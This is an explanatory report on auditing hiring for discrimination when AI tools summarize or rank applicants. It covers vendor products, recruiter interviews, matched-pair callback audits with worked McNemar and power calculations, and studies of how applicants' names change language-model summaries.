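# Auditing for discrimination when AI summarizes or ranks applicants and people decide

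## How AI summaries and rankings come between applicants and the people who decide

Employers have long used software to sort job applications when more arrive than their staff can read. Since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, much of that software has added large language models, which can read a résumé, rate it against a job posting and write a few sentences about the applicant. A human reviewer usually still chooses whom to interview, after seeing the AI's output and perhaps the original application. Either the AI or the reviewer can disadvantage applicants because of race, sex or another group membership.

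For decades, researchers have measured discrimination by human employers with matched-pair audits. They submit applications that are identical except for a cue to group membership, usually a name, and compare callbacks (interview invitations and other positive responses). These audits treat the employer as a single decision-maker, which is harder to defend when an AI system reads the application first. What researchers can learn from an audit then depends on how the software and the person divide the work.

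### One application, stage by stage

Vendors' documentation describes this division in fair detail, though it covers what the products can do, not which features customers switch on. Before an application for a nursing assistant job arrives, for example, the employer sets the criteria that the software will measure every applicant against. The job site Indeed drafts them from the job description and lets the employer separate must-haves from nice-to-haves. PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* describes a process in which a language model extracts skills from the posting and weights them, and the recruiter can correct the result.

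The software then parses the résumé into fields such as employers, dates and skills. This removes the layout and can also lose content. The job site Indeed warns employers that a qualification may be missing only because the résumé is poorly formatted. Some vendors also remove the name before the AI evaluates the résumé. Ashby, which makes recruiting software, redacts personal information before sending résumés to a model, and Jobvite's *Transparency and Ethical Behavior in HR* lists name, email address and home address among the data that its matching model does not consider. PageUp, by contrast, lists the name among the personal information that its matching feature may use, and states in the same document that the feature uses no demographic information. Both statements can be true because a name is not a demographic field, though it is the cue that a matched-pair audit varies.

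A ranker then scores, orders or shortlists the applicants. The job site Indeed gives each one a score from 0 to 100. Workday's *Concept* (2023), a help page for its HiredScore product, describes grades from A to D. Greenhouse, another maker of recruiting software, sorts applicants into categories from Strong to Limited. The résumé stays on file, but the applicant's place in the queue now depends on one number or label. Workday recommends using the grades to decide whom to review first, but acknowledges that a grade C applicant can turn out to be the better fit.

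PageUp explains its scoring in more detail than most. Its language model matches a skill in the résumé to a skill in the posting only where it finds clear evidence. A fixed formula then weights the matches and computes a score, which puts the applicant in one of five classes from Excellent Match to Not a Match. The formula, which the company presents as a safeguard, returns the same score whenever the inputs are the same. But if an applicant's name changed which skills the model found, the formula would carry that difference into the score. Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025) describes a grading AI that also draws on the employer's own hiring practices, so an employer's past preferences might affect the grade without anyone writing them into the criteria.

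An employer may tell applicants that a tool does not rank them even though recruiters can use it to do so. Vivian, an employer that uses Ashby's review tool, says in *How we use artificial intelligence* that the tool does not score or rank applicants. The tool marks each criterion as met, not met or undecided. But *AI-Assisted Application Review*, Ashby's manual for recruiters, explains how to add a column with the percentage of criteria met and sort by it. For an auditor, this is a ranking, because it moves the applicants with the highest percentages to the top of the queue.

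Ranking also happens before anyone applies, when recruiters search databases of profiles for people to approach. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant finds candidates for a vacancy and lists the skills behind each recommendation, according to Recruiting News Network's *LinkedIn's First Agent Hiring Assistant Expands Availability Globally After First Year*. People passed over in such a search never receive a rejection, so a count of rejections omits them.

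A summarizer writes a short text about an applicant for someone else to read, and it can come with or without a ranker. On Indeed, a summary of strengths and gaps appears next to the score; for the nursing assistant, it might note limited experience in restorative care. Arcoro's *Applicant Tracking Release Notes* (2026) describe a product that only summarizes. It shows three or four sentences and a list of skills in the candidate list, where the recruiter can read them without opening the résumé, and it gives no scores and filters nobody out. Arcoro promises "information, not decisions", but three or four sentences can hold only a fraction of a résumé, and selecting that fraction is already a kind of evaluation.

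In most of these products, reviewers can open the full résumé with a click and find whatever the AI left out, but they don't always do so. Indeed features a customer, a recruitment coordinator at a chain of senior-living homes, who used to spend five to seven minutes on each résumé. She now starts with a quick scan of the summary and no longer reviews every résumé. Indeed presumably chose her because she was satisfied, but the product is designed to save reviewers this time.

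Some employers hide applicants' names from reviewers. Teamtailor's *Anonymize candidate profiles to reduce unconscious bias* describes a mode that replaces the name with a pseudonym such as "Green Bear" and hides the résumé until the reviewer asks for it. Workable redacts the name, photo and address but leaves the initials visible. A name hidden at one stage can still appear at another. Greenhouse offers to anonymize résumés for reviewers, but when its notetaking tool summarizes an interview, Greenhouse sends the language model a transcript that includes the candidate's name and pronouns. Greenhouse's *Candidate Insights*, a feature that answers a recruiter's questions about one candidate, can also reveal details the candidate volunteered earlier, such as veteran status.

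These settings determine what a name-based audit can detect. If the AI never receives the name, changing it tests only the reviewer. If the reviewer never sees the name, any difference in outcomes between matched applicants must come through the AI. An outside auditor usually doesn't know which arrangement an employer uses, and sees only whether the applicant gets a callback.

### How many employers work this way

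SHRM, the US association for human-resources professionals, surveyed members of its research panel in December 2025. Of those who responded, 39% worked in organizations that had adopted AI in HR, and 27% reported AI in recruiting, more than in any other HR area. Routine uses included résumé parsing, and more advanced ones included matching candidates to jobs. AI was used in HR at 60% of organizations with at least 5,000 employees, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

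Commercial surveys report higher numbers. Hirevue, which sells AI interviews and assessments, reports in its *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) that 77% of HR teams use AI weekly or daily and 41% trust it. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a poll of 1,000 US hiring managers for the résumé-writing site Resume Genius. Of these managers, 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, but only 35% said they used it to screen or rank applications.

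Much of the spread probably comes from differences in what the surveys asked. A manager who drafts job advertisements with a chatbot uses AI in hiring, but this need not affect any applicant's chances. The most relevant figures are SHRM's 27% for recruiting of any kind and Resume Genius's 35% for screening and ranking. Together they suggest that a substantial minority of US employers put AI between applicants and reviewers. The share of applicants who encounter such a system is likely higher, because the largest employers use AI most.

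Vendors and surveys seem to disagree about whether AI rejects applicants automatically. Greenhouse states that its matching tool never does, and Arcoro makes a similar promise. But O'Bannon, in *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*, reports that 65% of hiring managers in another poll said AI rejects applicants before any human review. That figure deserves some caution because the poll, MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, asked 1,000 US human-resources employees mostly yes-or-no and single-choice questions online. Both accounts may also be true. Ashby lets recruiters filter applicants by the AI's verdict on a criterion and then act on the whole filtered list at once. A recruiter who rejects everyone on such a list in one step has formally made the decision, but without reading the applications, and might well call that automatic rejection.

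### What recruiters believe about their own control

The best evidence on how people work with these tools comes from interviews. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters for about an hour each between September and December 2025. They found 19 by messaging 560 people on LinkedIn and the other three through acquaintances and referrals. The participants worked in eight sectors, including biotechnology and publishing, and those who reported their experience had between one and 27 years. All 22 had used generative AI for hiring in their current job or a recent one.

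Fourteen of the 22 said they used ChatGPT. This matters for auditing because a general-purpose chatbot has none of the redaction, fixed criteria or vendor audits that specialized products advertise. One junior recruiter asked ChatGPT for the percentage match between a résumé and a job description, which made it a ranking tool that no vendor had tested for that purpose. Others used generative AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, to screen applicants, and to summarize résumés and interviews.

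Nearly all of the recruiters felt in charge, but their accounts of their daily work suggest they had less control than they thought. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" one said, and a recruitment director insisted that his team made no real hiring decisions with AI. Yet the same director had Gemini, Google's model, turn conversations with hiring managers into interview questions and rubrics, and these needed little further work. A recruiter who called her screening tool a filter said she did not need to double-check whom it filtered out. Another let an AI agent approve about 15% of candidates and moved them on "almost blindly", but felt in control because she remained responsible and the bot did what she told it. A recruiter who pasted AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

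Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" in recruiting because it shapes the criteria and the information, while recruiters count only the final choice as a decision. For example, the director's team ranked candidates inappropriately because it used an AI-written rubric without noticing that item seven did not belong. One recruiter, however, did not trust AI in screening at all, and another did not want it used in interviews.

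Interviews with 22 people cannot establish how often any of this happens. The researchers did not observe any hiring, so they inferred the actual control in their comparison from recruiters' own descriptions. The interviews also cannot show that the AI's influence harmed any group. They do make it plausible that the option to open the full résumé, on which vendors rest much of their case for human oversight, often goes unused. Experiments on how far reviewers follow AI advice test that more directly.

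In the interviews, several recruiters also said they had stopped trusting résumés that matched the posting too well, because applicants now polish them with AI. They relied instead on gut instinct, "vibe checks" and a sense of who would fit the company's culture. Surati and colleagues suspect that this increases bias, since earlier research links judgments of cultural fit to discrimination. If they are right, an employer could adopt an unbiased ranker and still make more biased decisions than before.

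### Where a name can change the result

An applicant's group membership can affect the outcome at three points. The ranker may place an applicant well below an equally qualified one from another group. The summarizer may describe the same work history in different terms or leave out different parts of it. The reviewer may read the same summary differently depending on the applicant's name. These effects can add up or cancel, and they can interact, for instance if a reviewer discounts a lukewarm summary for some applicants but not for others.

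The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report*, from the UK's data-protection regulator, describes products that inferred gender and ethnicity from an application or from the name alone, and others that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. A language model can respond to a name without any such feature, because the name is part of the text it reads.

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a practice that is neutral on its face selects one group at a substantially lower rate and the needs of the job do not justify it. Changing only the name on an application tests directly for disparate treatment but can easily miss disparate impact. For example, a rule against gaps in employment might exclude far more women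 than men and still treat both applications in a matched pair the same.

Vendors already commission both kinds of audit. The auditing firm Warden AI checks Greenhouse's matching tool for unequal results between groups and for results that change when names, gendered words or hobbies change. PageUp has the same firm run monthly audits for bias by sex and race. These audits test the AI but not the recruiter who reads its output. Surati and colleagues doubt that existing tests can capture bias where human and AI judgments are so intertwined, partly because a summary or a rubric doesn't map clearly to a final decision. A matched-pair audit of the whole process, including the reviewer, would at least end in a decision that an auditor can count. But if two applicants who differ only in name get different answers, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the AI, the reviewer or the two together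 caused the difference.

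## How matched-pair audits measure discrimination by people

Hiring records can show that a company interviews white applicants more often than Black ones, but rarely why. The employer read each applicant's full file, while a researcher sees only a few facts from it, so the difference might reflect a qualification the researcher cannot observe. In a matched-pair audit, the researcher writes the applications and therefore knows that the qualifications do not differ between the groups.

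According to Riach and Rich, British sociologists first developed the technique, and within a few decades researchers had used it in the labor, housing and product markets of 10 countries. Some researchers sent a white tester and a Black or Hispanic tester to apply for the same job in person, after matching them on details such as height and dialect and training them for several days. But two people are never identical, and testers who know the purpose of a study can change how they behave in the interview. Testers are also expensive, so researchers could afford few pairs, and one badly matched pair could strongly affect the result. Written applications avoid most of these problems.

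### From résumé to callback

The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan ran the best-known audit of this kind, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They began with real résumés that job seekers in Boston and Chicago had posted online more than six months earlier. They removed the names and contact details, and moved each résumé to the other city by replacing its schools and employers with local ones. They also sorted the résumés into higher and lower quality and strengthened the better ones by adding, for example, volunteer work or a certificate.

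The researchers next chose the names, using Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find first names that were much more common among Black babies than white ones, or the reverse. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name, with 30 respondents per name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many people did not associate with Black people.

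From July 2001 to May 2002, the researchers answered newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. For most advertisements, they picked two higher-quality and two lower-quality résumés that suited the job, then randomly chose one of each quality to carry a Black-sounding name. They faxed the résumés to the employer and waited for replies on voicemail lines and email accounts set up for the study.

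The four résumés had to differ, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. Each résumé had a white name for some employers and a Black name for others, so the differences in content cancel out over hundreds of advertisements, and the match holds only on average. In audits of language models, researchers can submit résumés that are identical except for the name.

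Later researchers took further steps to avoid detection. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent four applications to each of 9,220 US job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. They sent each advertisement no more than one application a day, each from a different university, and skipped employers with their own application forms. An employer who suspects a test may treat everyone equally during it, so suspicion that researchers don't notice would most likely make the measured gap too small.

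### What the large experiments found

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés, half with white names and half with Black names. Employers called back 9.65% of the white-named applicants and 6.45% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. The gap was as large as the estimated increase in callbacks from eight more years of work experience.

Better credentials did not close the callback gap between white and Black names. A higher-quality résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names, an increase the researchers could not distinguish from chance. One explanation they offer is that employers with a large pile of résumés stop reading when they see a Black name.

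The largest US experiment came two decades later. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), applied for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies or their subsidiaries. They aimed for 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county, and four pairs of applications per vacancy, with one white and one Black name in every pair. Between October 2019 and April 2021, they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs, mostly using software they had written. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. The gap in their main regression is 2.1 percentage points, though Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, give it as 1.6 points instead.

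The two experiments differ more in relative than in absolute terms. Applicants with white names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names in the first experiment and 9% more in the second, mainly because applicants in the second were called back about three times as often overall. The impact ratio (the callback rate for Black names divided by the rate for white names) was 0.67 in the first and 0.92 in the second. The same employer can look much better or worse depending on whether an auditor reports only the difference or only the ratio.

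Kline and colleagues also examined whether discrimination is spread evenly or concentrated in a few firms. Measured gaps differ between firms partly by chance, so they estimated the variation due to chance and subtracted it. The remaining variation had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the callbacks that Black applicants lost. The evidence of discrimination against Black applicants was strong enough at 23 firms that at most about one of them should be a false alarm.

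The average gap between men and women was almost zero, but the standard deviation across firms was 2.7 points. Some firms favored men and others favored women, so an auditor who pooled all 108 firms would have missed the discrimination at particular companies.

These firms took applications through online portals, so software may have screened some applicants before anyone read their files. Kline and colleagues found that gaps varied little with the outside company that ran a firm's hiring website, and concluded that screening algorithms probably did not cause the differences between firms. This evidence is indirect, because the comparison would miss a screening step that lowered Black applicants' chances equally everywhere. The audit also could not separate the effect of such a step from the effect of recruiters' decisions.

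The gap may also depend on the kind of job. In the audit by Braun and colleagues, which used 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates, Black men trailed white men by 5.1 points in management jobs and 1.7 points in office and administrative jobs. The researchers argue that gaps are larger when employers must rely on subjective judgment than when they can check applicants against fixed criteria. Earlier evidence is less clear. Bertrand and Mullainathan found similar gaps in all the occupations they studied, and Kline and colleagues found no clear link between the gap and a job's tasks once they compared jobs within the same firm.

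### Testing whether a gap is more than chance

The basic measure is the callback rate of one group minus the callback rate of the other. With matched pairs, the auditor can also count how each pair came out. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 pairs to 1,000 employers, with these results:

| | Black-named applicant called back | Black-named applicant not called back |
|---|---|---|
| White-named applicant called back | 200 | 36 |
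| White-named applicant not called back | 24 | 740 |

Employers called back 236 white-named applicants (23.6%) and 224 Black-named ones (22.4%), a gap of 1.2 points. In 940 of the 1,000 pairs, both applicants got the same answer, so those pairs add equally to both rates. The gap comes entirely from the other 60 pairs. Employers called back only the white-named applicant in 36 of them and only the Black-named applicant in 24, so the gap equals (36 − 24)/1,000.

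McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only these split pairs. If names made no difference, each split pair would be equally likely to favor either applicant, like a coin toss. Call the number that favored the white name b and the number that favored the Black name c. With a small correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers, the statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|36 − 24| − 1)² / 60 = 121/60 ≈ 2.0.

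The statistic must exceed 3.84 to reject chance at the usual 5% level, so this audit did not detect discrimination. With 60 split pairs, the auditor would have needed a division of at least 39 to 21.

The audit also hasn't shown that these employers treat applicants equally, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap, about −0.3 to 2.7 points, includes the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found with a far larger sample. A single split pair is little evidence of discrimination. An employer may call one of two similar applicants because the other's résumé arrived a day later, and in 24 of the split pairs only the Black-named applicant got a call.

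The same formula works for Bertrand and Mullainathan's results if one counts advertisements instead of pairs. Employers treated the two groups of names equally in 1,166 of the 1,323 advertisements, usually because nobody got a callback. They favored the white names in 111 and the Black names in 46. The statistic is 64²/157, or about 26, far larger than chance would produce.

McNemar's test treats the pairs as independent. If an auditor sends several pairs to the same vacancy, one recruiter's habits affect them all, so they provide less information than the same number of pairs sent to different vacancies. Kline and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by job instead of by application.

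### How many applications an audit needs

An auditor should work out the necessary sample before sending anything. The convention is to aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For two independent groups with a callback rate near p and a true gap of d, the number of applications per group is approximately

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a 2-point gap at a 25% callback rate, the formula gives 2 × 0.1875 × 7.84 / 0.0004, or about 7,350 applications per group and 14,700 in all. Because the gap d is squared, detecting one half as large takes four times as many applications.

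By this measure, Bertrand and Mullainathan needed only about 1,130 applications per group, because their gap was larger and their callback rate lower, and they sent 2,435. Kline and colleagues sent far more than they needed to detect the average gap, but at most about 500 per group to any single firm. With 500 applications per group and a 25% callback rate, an auditor can reliably detect only gaps of about 7.7 percentage points or more.

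Pairing can considerably reduce the number of pairs needed, because the two outcomes in a pair tend to be related. Both applicants are rejected if the vacancy has already closed, and both get callbacks if the employer is desperate for staff. If only 6% of pairs split, as in the example above, about 1,200 pairs are enough to detect a 2-point gap. If the outcomes were independent, 37.5% of pairs would split at a 25% callback rate, and the auditor would still need 7,350 pairs. An auditor seldom knows in advance what share of pairs will split, so it is safer to plan with the calculation for independent groups.

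It is hard to judge whether a single employer discriminates, as *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) shows. The paper named the companies in its experiment and graded 97 of them on the proportional gap between white and Black callback rates, leaving out 11 with very few callbacks or vacancies. The average gap was about 10%, and the typical standard error for a single company was also about 10 percentage points. At 21 companies, the raw callback rate was higher for Black names, but the researchers could not rule out that all 21 results were due to chance.

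They therefore combined each company's result with the likely range of gaps implied by the other companies' results, and gave two companies different grades only when the evidence for ranking one above the other was strong. Most companies received the middle of three grades. Only two, the auto-parts company Genuine Parts and the car dealer AutoNation, received the worst, with an estimated average gap of 24%. Fourteen received the best, with an average of 3%. When the researchers also accounted for each company's industry, the number with the worst grade rose from two to nine. A company's grade can thus depend on how its competitors behave. Kline and colleagues caution that the grades are not legal findings.

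### What a name tells an employer

A name like Lakisha may suggest a poor family as well as a Black one. If employers were reacting to social class, an audit would still have found unequal treatment, but the researchers would have misidentified the cause. The sociologist S. Michael Gaddis and other researchers have shown that the names parents choose vary with their education and income.

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this explanation with data on mothers' education. Among Black girls in Massachusetts named Kenya, 70% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 31% of those named Latonya. If class drove the results, Kenya should have received more callbacks, but Kenya's callback rate was 8.7% and Latonya's was 9.1%. Within each of the four race and sex groups, names from more educated families received slightly fewer callbacks, though none of these correlations was statistically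 significant. A better address also did not help Black applicants more than white ones, though one might expect it to if it offset an impression of poverty.

With only about 70 applications for each male name and 200 for each female name, that test could easily have missed a moderate effect of class. The later experiment had 76 first names and many more applications, and Kline and colleagues again found no significant differences among names of the same race and sex. In their report card, they estimated how callback rates were distributed across first names, using a statistical model that had no information about which names were Black or white. Most of the names clustered around two rates, 22.6% and 24.4%, close to the averages for the two races. They also cite a survey in which perceptions of social class varied about as much among names of one race as between the races, so if class mattered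 much, callback rates should have varied widely within each race too. Class may still play some part, but it seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Employers may also miss the signal altogether. In surveys by Gaddis that Braun and colleagues summarize, people recognized a set of Black first names as Black 75% of the time on average, and 82.5% of the time when a typically Black surname followed. Employers who miss the signal cannot act on it, so the measured gap will be smaller than the gap facing applicants whose race the employer knows. Kline and colleagues chose their additional names by how common each name was in each race, and their list includes Maurice, one of the names that Bertrand and Mullainathan had dropped. Conversely, many Black applicants have names that don't signal race, and an audit with distinctive names may overstate the discrimination they face at this stage.

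### Equal averages, unequal spread

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a more technical objection in 1993. Even if employers correctly believe that two groups are equally qualified on average, they may think one group varies more in qualities a résumé does not mention. That belief alone can produce a gap in callbacks.

For example, suppose an employer calls applicants whose overall quality exceeds a bar set one unit above the average of the matched résumés. Qualities the résumés don't mention have a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 1.2 in the second. The bar is the same for everyone, but 15.9% of the first group clear it, compared with 20.2% of the second, a gap of 4.3 points. If the bar is one unit below the average instead, 84.1% of the first group clear it, compared with 79.8% of the second. An audit's result could therefore depend on how strong the researcher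 made the résumés.

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, showed how to correct for this if the audit also varies qualifications that affect hiring. In the example, suppose a certificate is worth half a unit to everyone. It moves the first group 0.5 standard deviations closer to the high bar, but the second group only 0.42, because that group is more spread out. The ratio of these two effects, 1.2, equals the ratio of the spreads. Once the auditor knows this ratio, a statistical model can separate the effect of unequal spread from any difference in how the employer treats the groups.

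The correction assumes that employers value the certificate equally for both groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that better résumés helped Black applicants less than white applicants, which in Neumark's framework suggests that the unmentioned qualities vary more among Black applicants. These employers called back fewer than one applicant in ten. When standards are this high, greater variation should help Black applicants, so the raw gap would understate discrimination. But the same pattern would appear if some employers stopped reading at a Black name, and those employers would give Black applicants no credit for the certificate. Braun and colleagues found instead that, in jobs with fixed criteria, certain credentials helped applicants who were not white men more than they helped white men. An auditor therefore has to vary qualifications in each new study rather than reuse the correction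 from an earlier one.

The objection is serious for an economist who wants to know whether employers are prejudiced. It matters less for a regulator, because rejecting an applicant over a belief about racial groups is still disparate treatment.

### Applications that affect each other

Fictitious applicants for the same vacancy may affect one another's chances. *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?* (Phillips, 2019) reanalyzed several experiments and found that applicants received more callbacks when the other fictitious applicants happened to be stronger.

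Sending several résumés to the same employer can distort the measured gap because the two groups face different competitors. When an auditor sends two white-named and two Black-named résumés, each white-named applicant competes with one white-named and two Black-named applicants, while each Black-named applicant competes with two white-named and one Black-named. If employers see white names as a sign of quality, Black-named applicants face competitors who seem stronger. Based on Phillips's finding, this would raise Black-named applicants' callbacks and make the gap look too small.

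Bertrand and Mullainathan considered a related worry, that their résumés might change the racial mix of the applicant pool, but thought it unlikely because employers often receive hundreds of résumés. Braun and colleagues tested for interference directly. They had drawn each applicant's name independently, so the mix of names varied by chance between advertisements, and they found no sign that the mix affected the gaps. This is reassuring about the names but does not contradict Phillips, whose result concerns the quality of the competing applicants. An auditor can avoid the problem by sending only one application to each vacancy, but then loses the paired comparison and any reduction it allows in the 7,350 applications per group.

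### After the callback

An audit that uses written applications ends at the interview invitation, so it doesn't measure who gets hired. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that they could not translate their results into gaps in hiring or pay. The gap in employment may be smaller than the gap in callbacks, because not every interview leads to an offer. But Braun and colleagues cite research by Lincoln Quillian and others that found larger gaps between majority and minority applicants in job offers than in callbacks. The audits also cover only advertised jobs, mostly at entry level, and not those that people find through friends and relatives. For an auditor interested in how employers screen applications, though, the callback is the right outcome to measure, because it's the decision that the screening leads to.

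### The cost to employers

Recruiters who read fictitious applications have not agreed to take part in an experiment, and they lose time they could have given to real applicants. Kline and colleagues sent eight applications to a typical vacancy. If a recruiter spent five to seven minutes on each résumé, as Indeed's featured customer once did, those eight would have taken 40 to 56 minutes, and all the applications in the experiment would have taken 7,000 to 10,000 hours. Many recruiters surely read faster, but some also spent time leaving messages for the fictitious applicants.

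The usual defense of testing employers without telling them is that they would behave differently if they knew, and that no other method isolates the effect of a name so cleanly. This defense works only if the audit is large enough to show whether employers discriminate, because a smaller one takes up their time without answering that question.

The ethics boards of two universities ruled that the experiment by Braun and colleagues did not count as research on human subjects, and the researchers agreed to keep the audited organizations anonymous. Kline and colleagues instead published the names of the companies they audited, arguing that customers, employees and managers might respond to the information faster than regulators could.

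## What an applicant's name changes in an AI summary

To audit an AI summarizer, researchers change the name on a résumé, have the AI summarize it again, and measure how much the two summaries differ. They can generate hundreds of thousands of summaries this way, but the results are harder to interpret than those of an audit that varies the names on applications and counts callbacks. Two summaries of the same résumé can differ by a dozen words without harming anyone. Researchers have to decide which differences could keep someone from getting an interview, and work out how many of those would have appeared even if the name had stayed the same.

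### Omission, emphasis and wording

A summarizer can leave out a fact that would have helped the applicant, or it can make the fact vague, mention it only briefly, or describe it in weaker words. The clearest examples come from social care in England, where social workers write short descriptions of the older people they assess, and other staff rely on these records when they decide how much help someone needs and how soon.

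Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took written accounts of 617 people from one London authority and made a gender-swapped copy of each. Four models summarized both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024. The other two, from 2019, served as a comparison.

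The older models' summaries mostly differed in what they left out. One summary of a man with dementia mentioned that he had made new friends in his care home and enjoyed singing. The matching summary of a woman said instead that she needed support with her basic care and might wander.

Gemma more often changed the emphasis depending on the person's gender. It wrote that a man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but that a woman with the same record had "subsequent health complications". Many of its summaries of women began by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs. Smith's..."), which left less space for the woman's needs. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times in summaries of women and 2,726 times in summaries of men. Words about physical health were about 5% more common in summaries of men, and words about mental health were 8% more common.

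Gemma also used different wording for men and women. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for a woman. It described men as having a "complex medical history" where it described women as having a "medical history" or managing well "despite" their limitations. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and compared them with the original records to find out whether Gemma was adding illnesses for men or omitting them for women. Only 18 terms, across all four models, had no basis in the record, so the differences came mainly from omission.

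With Llama 3, Rickman found no difference between men and women on any measure.

An auditor also has to know what decision a summary will inform. Gemma's summaries of men were more negative in tone, but this could favor men, because the summaries help to allocate care and someone who sounds more ill may get more of it. An auditor who looked only at tone might conclude that Gemma was biased against men. In a job application, the same emphasis on illness would harm the applicant. Rickman did not test whether care staff would have made different decisions after reading the two versions.

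Tools that measure tone can themselves be biased. Before using three automatic sentiment measures on the summaries, Rickman ran them on the original records and dropped one because it gave different scores to texts that differed only in gender. The other two passed but barely agreed on which summaries were positive (the correlation was 0.09), which is a good reason to read examples as well as scores.

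Leaving information out of a summary can also protect an applicant. In an early study of résumé summaries, *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2023), Veldanda, Grob and colleagues added sentences about parental leave, pregnancy or support for a political party to 334 real résumés, using the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. They then asked three chatbots to keep only the information most important for employment. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 mentioned a pregnancy in 2.5% to 6% of its summaries, while Anthropic's Claude mentioned it in 80% to 94%. Employers should not consider pregnancy when hiring, so GPT-3.5's summaries were better in this respect.

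Veldanda and colleagues also asked each model whether the applicant suited a job category such as teaching. When Claude read full résumés, it rejected pregnant women and women returning from leave significantly more often. When it read its own summaries, only one significant gap remained, even though most of the summaries still mentioned the pregnancy. The researchers guess that a summary makes it easier for a model to focus on relevant information. The result may not carry over to real screening, where employers choose which of several suitable applicants to interview. The models tested are also long out of date.

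The study found no significant bias by race in how the models classified applicants, but its figures suggest that names affected what one model left out of its summaries. Across the three job categories combined, GPT-3.5 mentioned a two-year parental leave in 45% of summaries for White names and 36% for Black names. The rate was higher for White names among both men and women in all three categories. If mentioning the leave hurts an applicant, omitting it more often favored applicants with Black names.

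### Separating the name from the noise

A gap of nine percentage points across more than a thousand summaries is unlikely to be due to chance. But an auditor who compares one applicant's summaries under two names cannot tell whether the name caused a difference, because a language model may write something different each time it runs. Most systems choose words partly at random. Even when a developer sets the model to always take the most probable next word, tiny numerical differences in the computation can change which of two almost equally probable words it picks, and everything after that word may change.

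The noise floor is how much an output varies when the same input, including the name, is run again. Suppose the description of a nursing assistant's experience changes in 30 of 100 summaries when an auditor swaps the name, and in 28 of 100 when the auditor reruns the original name. The name then accounts for only about two of the 30 changes, but an auditor who skipped the rerun would attribute all 30 to the name.

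In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with nearly a million summaries. They started with 1,073 fictitious careers covering 232 job titles, added job duties from a US government database, and produced up to five versions of each résumé, for 5,118 in all. They paired every résumé with three real job postings and gave it eight names, one for each combination of male or female with White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Four models (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5) summarized each combination of résumé, posting and name twice, producing 5,118 × 3 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 982,656 summaries.

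Each summary had to have exactly four sentences. The first three could only report experience found in the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how that experience fitted the job. The models also had to write "the applicant" and "they" in place of names and gendered pronouns. The first name was omitted from 99.6% of the summaries, and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun. The name could therefore influence a reader of these summaries only through its effect on the rest of the text. The researchers discarded summaries in the wrong format, as well as incomplete sets of eight, which left 928,568 summaries.

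On average, the eight groups got almost the same summaries. Average length differed by less than one word, and average sentiment by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The mix of topics, such as managerial or technical work, in the factual sentences differed by less than two percentage points.

Changing the applicant's name slightly changed the wording of the summaries. Nghiem and colleagues measured the overlap between two summaries as the number of different words they share divided by the number of different words that appear in either. Changing the name reduced this overlap by up to 0.07 more than a rerun did for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and by at most 0.01 more for GPT-4o-mini.

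The factual sentences stayed close to the résumé. The researchers used a program that estimates the probability that a résumé supports a given sentence, and the estimates were mostly high. One researcher read 50 of the sentences the program had flagged as doubtful and judged 40 to be fair paraphrases and only three to be inventions. The estimates did vary between the eight names, most of all in GPT-4o-mini's third sentence, where the highest and lowest were 0.30 apart on average. This is not good evidence that names change the facts in a summary, because there is no baseline showing how far apart the estimates would be with the name unchanged. Eight reruns under a single name would also produce different estimates, and GPT-4o-mini's wording changed more often between reruns than that of the other models.

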